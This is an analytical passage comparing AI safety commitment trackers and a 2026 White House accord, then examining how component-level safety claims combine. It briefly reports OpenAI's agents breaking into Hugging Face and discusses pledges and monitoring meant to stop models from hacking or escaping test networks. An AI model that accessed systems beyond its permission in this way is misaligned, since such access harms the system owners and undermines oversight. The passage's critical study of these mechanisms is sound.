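The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, so its members may be more careful than other companies, or better at documenting what they do.

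Weight security had the lowest average score, which the study gives as 17% in its summary but 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the company scores. Of the 16 companies, 11 met none of the three indicators, three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two each, and the other two must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total, so a commitment's share of the total depends on how many indicators its wording produced. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while weight security has three and makes up 10%. A company that published thorough reports but left its weights unprotected could still score 90%.

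Commitments that don't apply to a company also distort the totals. A company with no audio or image models gets all four points for labelling. If such a company scored 11 out of 30, or 37%, removing those four indicators would leave it with 7 out of 26, or 27%. Weight security can instead lower a score, because a company with nothing to publish about its weights gets a zero. The researchers acknowledge that this commitment is a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models.

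### The seventh commitment, split

The seventh commitment has the title "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does the company advance AI safety research?
- Does the company take steps to advance privacy?
- Does the company take steps to protect children?

This split follows the wording closely, but it has no separate indicators for two parts of the original text. One is companies' work to "proactively manage the risks of AI", and the other is harmful bias and discrimination, which the full title mentions. The first omission is understandable, since managing risks could mean almost anything, but a question about bias would have been no harder to score than the one about privacy.

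To answer the first question, the scorers needed a more specific test. They checked whether a company identified a trust and safety team, and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. OpenAI failed this test, although it ranked first overall. The test is reasonable, but the researchers devised it, and a company could say it never agreed to it.

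The yes-or-no question "Does the company advance AI safety research?" is vague because it doesn't specify which research counts, how much is enough, or whether the company must do more than it did before signing. A company could publish one paper on detecting AI-made images, move half its safety researchers to product work, and still arguably earn a yes. Altman's alleged pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety research was much easier to check. A tracker could similarly check whether the company used at least 10% of its research computing in 2027 on a published list of safety projects, with an auditor confirming the share.

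The question about children has a similar problem. Meta got the point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American organisations that fight child abuse. But the researchers note that Meta's end-to-end encryption prevents detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal, because the White House had set no standard for weighing the two. They question whether commitments this broad are meaningful.

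### What a zero means

A zero means that the search didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Either the company had published nothing relevant or its documents gave too little detail. OpenAI, for example, got a zero for a programme to detect insider threats, but it may well have run one and kept it secret, since publishing the details could help a thief.

A score of one is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used only what companies had deliberately published about themselves and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treats companies evenly, since each controls the evidence about itself. But a company that describes a safeguard and later switches it off can keep the point until it changes the document.

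The meaning of a zero also depends on what the company promised. A company could keep its promise to protect model weights without telling anyone, but missing documents are strong evidence that it broke its promise to report publicly. The study's single percentage combines both kinds of zero.

Some scores of zero may be for promises that had not yet taken effect. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. The version signed that September applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and acknowledge that the commitments might also cover other models. A company that never released a model above the stated level could argue that the commitments never applied to it.

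Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. For the other 117, all four researchers discussed the evidence until they agreed on a score. They published every final score with its justification, so a company or a critic can dispute a particular point.

The study describes the scorers' 75.6% agreement as substantial, but that is generous for yes-or-no questions. Two scorers answering at random, each saying yes 53% of the time, would have agreed on about half the judgements, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. The scorers settled each disagreement through discussion, but another group could reasonably have reached different answers. About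 seven judgements per company were disputed, and OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and existential safety. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies to fill gaps, for example on whistleblower protection. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

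Seven experts read the evidence on a company, organised under 37 indicators, and give the company a grade from A to F in each domain. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters, so the grade is not a sum of indicator scores. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them.

Suppose two reviewers correctly give a company an A for its published safety framework and an F for dropping its pledge to pause. If one gives the framework three-quarters of the weight, the company's overall score is 3.0, or a B, but if the other gives the pledge three-quarters of the weight, it is 1.0, or a D.

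Averaging reviewers' grades hides any disagreement between them. Seven Cs average to a C, and so do three As, a C and three Fs. The Future of Life Institute names its reviewers and publishes their recommendations but keeps their individual grades confidential, which may help them be frank about powerful companies. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain without names would take little effort and would show readers how much the reviewers agreed.

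Expert judgement catches things that a checklist misses. The White House study gave Meta a point for protecting children regardless of what else the company did, whereas a reviewer can compare what a company does with what it says. The index reports that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. Reviewers can also judge that a genuine effort is too small. The index's reviewers called the industry's attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate", and no company got more than a C- in that domain.

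This is a large part of why the leading companies can score around 80% in one tracker and do so badly on existential safety in the other. Wang and colleagues looked for a minimum step towards each promise, while the institute's reviewers grade against absolute standards of what safety requires. Those standards are contested. The institute is an advocacy group, and one of its reviewers runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, so a critic could fairly expect strict grades. Strictness alone would probably lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much.

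A grade also depends on when the evidence was collected. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published the index in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI came first in risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. That grade may have been fair on the evidence available in June, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI contained the models it was testing.

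### Disclosure and the Seoul promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids one of these difficulties by scoring only disclosure. If a company publishes nothing about its training data, a zero for disclosing training data is correct, and scorers don't have to guess what the company does in private. The index uses 100 indicators covering how a developer built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index's first edition.

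The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the second edition (May 2024) to 40 in the third (December 2025). In the third edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The drop doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive, because the third edition changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company can score well by candidly describing a dangerous model.

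The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include one promise that is easier to track. The 16 companies that made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before a summit in France the following February. Four more companies joined later. METR keeps a list of published frameworks, and in December 2025 its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve, or 60% of the 20 signatories.

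The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish by a set date, so anyone can identify a breach without confidential access if a company has published nothing by then. Mistral and Z.ai both signed, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that each publish a full framework.

The rest of the Seoul text is much harder to score. Companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Counting documents gives a framework without measurable thresholds the same credit as one that has them. The institute's reviewers found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

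### The scoring rules compared

| Tracker | Silence | Partial fulfilment | Weighting | Revised pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Scores zero | A constructive step can earn the full point | Every indicator counts equally | Not scored, because the 2023 text is the standard |
| AI Safety Index | Reviewers decide what it means, after a survey gives the company a chance to answer | A grade from A to F | Each reviewer decides | Reviewers can mark a company down |
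| Transparency Index | Scores zero, which is what the index measures | Yes or no on each of 100 indicators | Every indicator counts equally | Not scored, unless the company discloses less |
| METR's list of frameworks | The company is missing from the list | Any published framework counts | None | The company stays on the list |

The last column matters most for frontier safety policies, because companies write these and can rewrite them. A company that weakens its pledge to pause keeps its place on METR's list and loses no points in the Transparency Index. Only the AI Safety Index can penalise the change, and its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. But because the weights are secret, readers can't tell how much the change lowered Anthropic's score, which was still the highest.

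A company's standing can vary widely between trackers. IBM came first in the Transparency Index with 95 out of 100, but only seventh in the White House study with 53%, and the AI Safety Index doesn't grade it. The two scores are about a year apart, but the difference in what they measure probably matters more. The Transparency Index gives developers credit for publishing details of their data and computing, which IBM does extensively. The White House indicators also cover conduct, such as guarding model weights, where IBM scored zero. IBM's 95 is therefore useful to a buyer who wants to know what went into a model, but is little help in judging whether the model could be stolen.

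The two trackers also rank OpenAI and Anthropic in a different order. OpenAI came first in the White House study by one indicator, while Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index overall and in five of its six domains. OpenAI's lead is too small to interpret, given how many judgements the scorers disputed. Anthropic's lead is more substantial, and it reflects later evidence and subjects that the White House commitments barely covered, such as company governance. Either company could therefore truthfully advertise that it ranked first for safety by citing the tracker that favours it.

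### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, rather than a term for machines far beyond human ability.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems found.

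None of these promises had a date until 3 December, when the White House published five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table combines these deadlines with the accord's other pledges and sorts them all by how easily the public could check them.

| Pledge | Deadline | Can the public check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
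| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes | The company either announces one or doesn't |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company names the auditor | The auditor has no deadline for finishing |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Partly | A company can announce a team without giving it staff or authority |
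| Meet regularly with the other companies to set standards | None | Partly | "Regularly" could mean monthly or every two years |
| Ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | None | Only when it fails | A victim can expose a breach, but nobody can confirm that there were none |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | No | The standards are internal |
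| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No | A company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |
| Monitor abilities and alignment with robust controls | None | No | "Robust" has no stated test |
| Fix the problems that the teams and auditors find | None | No | Only insiders and auditors see the list of problems |

The public can check mainly the pledges to set something up, and few of those about whether it works. The deadlines are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out. Meeting the deadlines may also require more change at some companies than at others. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, now part of SpaceX, so a named team with real authority would be a visible change there. A company that already has such a team could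 meet the deadline by renaming it.

The promise about hacking is the most important and the most oddly worded. A single break-in would breach its literal wording, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents before they signed. But whether access was "unintended" depends on what the developer intended, so a company that tells its agents to find flaws in a test network could dispute which parts of an escape it had intended. A promise that models will not enter any system without its owner's permission would leave less room for dispute.

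The auditor's role is also unclear. Anthropic might point to METR, which fits the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" and whose staff already have employee-like access. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so Anthropic can't hire it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a loophole. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from rules about who may do it, but the objection is sound. If a company can choose any auditor, set the scope and receive the report privately, the public learns very little from the fact that it hired one.

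Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable, for example through a progress report after six months. The December dates add some precision. The accord's commitments are not tailored to each company, since they are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that mainly develop models. As for public verification, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

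Enforcement is also weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force that agreed the deadlines has no statutory authority. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC, which has the most experience with companies' broken promises to consumers. A company could make its pledges enforceable by copying them into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

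Reactions differ on how much the accord settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the accord saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but this wording doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

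A tracker could score the five dated pledges on 1 February 2027, but the scores would depend on its rules. Suppose a company hires a capable auditor in December, doesn't disclose the hire, and cancels its board meeting. Under the White House study's rules, it would get a zero for the auditor even though it had kept that promise. It might get a point for the meeting if it had published an agenda, because it had promised only to aim for a meeting. To avoid both errors, the tracker would have to ask each company for the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the meeting, and report a refusal to answer separately from a failure to act.

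## Whether verified components add up to safety

A product can be unsafe even if a tracker correctly finds that the company kept every commitment on the tracker's list. A company with that record would probably want to go back to calling its product "safe".

### Four ways the parts mislead

The list may leave out something important, such as the security of the model's weights, which few parents would think to include under "safe for teenagers". Brundage and colleagues describe companies that defend their public product well but leave the servers holding their model weights exposed. If someone stole the weights of the teenagers' assistant, they could offer teenagers a copy without the age filter, the alerts or the restricted version, even if an auditor had verified all three safeguards.

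Components can also conflict. Suppose the company promises to delete a teenager's conversations within 30 days of a request and to investigate every serious injury. A 15-year-old asks for deletion and is seriously injured six weeks later. The company keeps both promises, but its investigators can't read the conversations because they have been deleted.

Auditors may check different components on different versions of a system. Suppose one auditor verifies in March that the assistant handles crisis conversations well. In May the company gives it a memory of past chats, and in June another auditor verifies that the parental alerts work. Both reports are accurate, but nobody has shown that any single version has both properties.

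The March result may not carry over to the June version, because even a small change can make old evidence worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a tool that judges whether software passed its tests. Engineers validated the tool on the previous version of the software, and the requirements have since changed a little. An unsound tool could have done as well as a sound one on the old version, so the validation is no evidence about the requirements that changed.

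Companies may commit only to what is easy to verify. Suppose clinicians list 20 things a safe assistant must do, and the company commits to the eight it can prove with logs or a simple test. It can truthfully report that auditors verified 100% of its commitments, even if it left out how the assistant handles long emotional conversations because that is hard to test. Reporting "eight of 20" would be fairer, but only if someone other than the company writes the list.

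Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's overall risk from a part or a simplified picture of what it does. They describe four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but the company adds a tool or loosens a filter after the audit.
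- Safe components in an unsafe assembly: a model refuses harmful requests in a single chat but enables harm as an agent that chains together many actions.
- Boundary mismatch: the company protects its public product better than the weights behind it.

Judging OpenAI in July by ChatGPT's safeguards would have been the first of these errors, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those safeguards. Auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, would catch more of these errors but cost more. It would still leave out the family that receives an alert, even though a teenager's safety also depends on them.

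### Ten components at 95%

Suppose "safe for teenagers" requires ten components, and an auditor is 95% confident in each. The probability that all ten hold depends on how their failures are related.

| Relationship between failures | Calculation | Probability that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| No two components ever fail together | 1 − 10 × 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Failures are independent | 0.95¹⁰ | 0.60 |
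| All ten always fail together | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If an auditor has 95% confidence in each of ten components but doesn't know how their failures are related, the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Failures often share a cause, which raises this probability but also means that a single fault can remove several protections at once. For example, one wrong age estimate might disable the filter, the alerts and the restricted version together. About 99.5% confidence in each component would be enough for 95% confidence in all ten, however their failures were related.

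The auditor also needs confidence in the completeness claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) multiplies confidence in the components by confidence in side-claims of this kind. If the auditor is 80% confident that the list is complete, overall confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.48. Proving all ten components beyond doubt would raise it only to 0.80.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying the components' probabilities in general, because it gives a very low figure for almost any large argument. Multiplying also lowers confidence in some cases where it should rise, such as when an argument adds a second, different test for the same fault. But the product is exact when every component is necessary and each estimate already assumes that the earlier components hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett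 and colleagues examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer had to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise its safety case within five days and take the system offline within another day. The paper's confidence figures for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22% for the whole claim.

A low figure doesn't mean that the product is probably dangerous, only that the argument for its safety may be wrong. If P is the probability that the argument is right, then

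overall risk = P × (risk if it is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply in one crisis conversation in a million if the argument is right, and in one in a thousand if it is wrong. If the probability P that the argument is right is 0.60, the overall risk is about one in 2,500. Lowering the one-in-a-million rate would hardly change that, but raising P to 0.99 would reduce the risk to about one in 91,000.

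### Averages and fatal failures

Suppose one assistant scores 98 out of 100 on nine components but only 30 on replies to teenagers in crisis, while a second scores 91 on all ten. The first averages 91.2 and the second 91.0, so ranking by average puts the more dangerous assistant slightly ahead. If every component must score at least 90, only the second assistant passes.

Average confidence also depends on how finely someone splits the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by two critics, Graydon and Holloway, in which confidence is 95% in one component and 50% in another, for an average of 72.5%. Replacing the stronger component with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, because cutting one test into ten would leave less confidence in each piece. That is a fair answer for an honest engineer, but a company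 that writes its own list has a reason to split its strengths more finely than its weaknesses.

Averaging makes sense when each component covers a separate share of the risk. If three hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence that the company has dealt with them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the weighted average is 90.5%. Even here, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a figure only after reviewers have accepted every component as true, so a single unaccepted component prevents the calculation, however strong the others are.

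If every component must pass, a longer list makes a sound product more likely to fail by mistake, as also happens in fact-checking when claims are split into many parts. With ten independent tests that each wrongly fail a sound component 5% of the time, a sound product will fail at least one about 40% of the time. The rule also gives the same result to a product whose complaints desk narrowly misses its target and one whose assistant encourages self-harm. A sensible compromise is to decide before testing which components are essential, require all of those to pass, and report the others separately.

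### Searching for doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assurance cases, relies less on these numbers than on a search for defeaters. They want an argument to be "indefeasible", meaning its developers have looked for every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

A rebutting defeater is evidence against a claim, while an undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence for the claim is too weak. For example, a company might have tested its alerts only on old accounts. In the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts, the institute's finding was a rebutting defeater, and OpenAI's reply about the delay in linking accounts was an attempt to defeat that finding.

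In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) mark each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim with an unresolved defeater, or objection, is unsupported. If the defeater proves correct, the claim usually stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a good objection to an argument doesn't necessarily disprove its conclusion. Likewise, if a component turns out to be false, the umbrella claim loses its support but could still be true for some other reason.

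Developers can accept a doubt as a residual risk if they show that its likelihood and worst consequences together fall below a threshold. Small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable when 100 would not be. Barrett and colleagues point out that practitioners must choose the thresholds themselves, which leaves a company some room to be lenient.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding against bias with a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A developer can still make the search for defeaters look thorough by listing many weak ones and rebutting them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks developers to record why they dismiss each doubt, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

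### The case against splitting

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can secure it part by part. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but meeting the specification may not be enough for safety. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while releasing poison into the neighbourhood.

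Her example of how sound decisions can combine into a disaster is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer, who normally checked them, had left early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The crew had also lowered the bow with ballast water because the port's loading ramp didn't suit the ship, and the open car deck let the incoming water run to one side. Open doors alone might not have sunk the ship, since a sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the schedule and the crossing each made reasonable decisions given what they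 knew, without seeing how those decisions affected the others.

On this view, a list of verified components can do harm by making people stop looking for problems. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and found that they had created a "culture of paper safety".

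People who work on safety cases concede part of this. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins writes that a safety case treated as a paperwork exercise has little value and is likely to become "shelf-ware". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but they say some other objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

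The main reply to Leveson's side is that an umbrella safety claim is nearly impossible to refute unless it is broken up. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a forum post, compares AI models with metal rods. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, temperature range and period of use, and a rod that doesn't meet its rating has failed. The post argues that checking an AI model's safety is meaningless if nobody has stated what would count as failure.

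Commenters objected that a written standard doesn't change how safe a rod is, and that a product can meet a bad standard and still be dangerous. The post's author accepted the distinction between what is true and what people know, and argued more narrowly that nobody can reasonably call a system safe in some respect without an idea of what being unsafe in that respect would mean. This version is much easier to defend. A large enough catastrophe would refute a safety claim that hasn't been split into parts, on anyone's definition, but the company can answer any smaller failure by saying that "safe" never covered it.

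Leveson's objection is a good reason not to infer that a system is safe because its parts are, but a weaker reason not to split the safety claim. Her own approach uses specific constraints on the whole system. For example, an automated train's doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency. Both constraints can be checked, and writing them side by side exposes the conflict between them. The commitments that make up an umbrella claim can also cover the whole product. A company could commit to running a three-month trial with 500 families and publishing every case in which a teenager in danger got no help, whichever safeguard failed. The trial would reveal some of the interactions that separate tests miss, though 500 families might be too few to catch rare ones.

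### What an honest summary could say

A company can report its results without turning them back into the word "safe". For the teenagers' assistant, an invented summary dated 30 June 2027 might read like this:

| Part of the summary | Contents |
|---|---|
| Verified | Six components, all on the version on sale in June. They include the restricted version for users who state an age under 18, and replies to parents within two working days |
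| Refuted | One component. Alerts reached 16 of 20 linked parents within an hour, and the company had promised at least 19 |
| Unchecked | Three components. The auditor couldn't search the backups for deleted chats, nobody has tested conversations longer than two hours, and the trial with families hasn't finished |
| Completeness claim | Eight clinicians drew up the list using a year of complaints. Two of them thought it should also cover emotional dependence, and the company disagreed |

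This summary doesn't establish whether the assistant is "safe for teenagers", but a parent can still learn from it that the alerts shouldn't be relied on and that nobody has checked for emotional dependence. A headline score of 60% would hide both facts.

The completeness row needs the most care because the company has the strongest reason to overstate it. The auditor should write that row, including any disagreement, and the company should say who chose the clinicians. After each new version, every verified component it could affect should go back to "unchecked". For example, if the company fixes the alerts by sending them sooner, the auditor should also recheck how many false alarms parents receive, because parents who get too many may stop reading the alerts.
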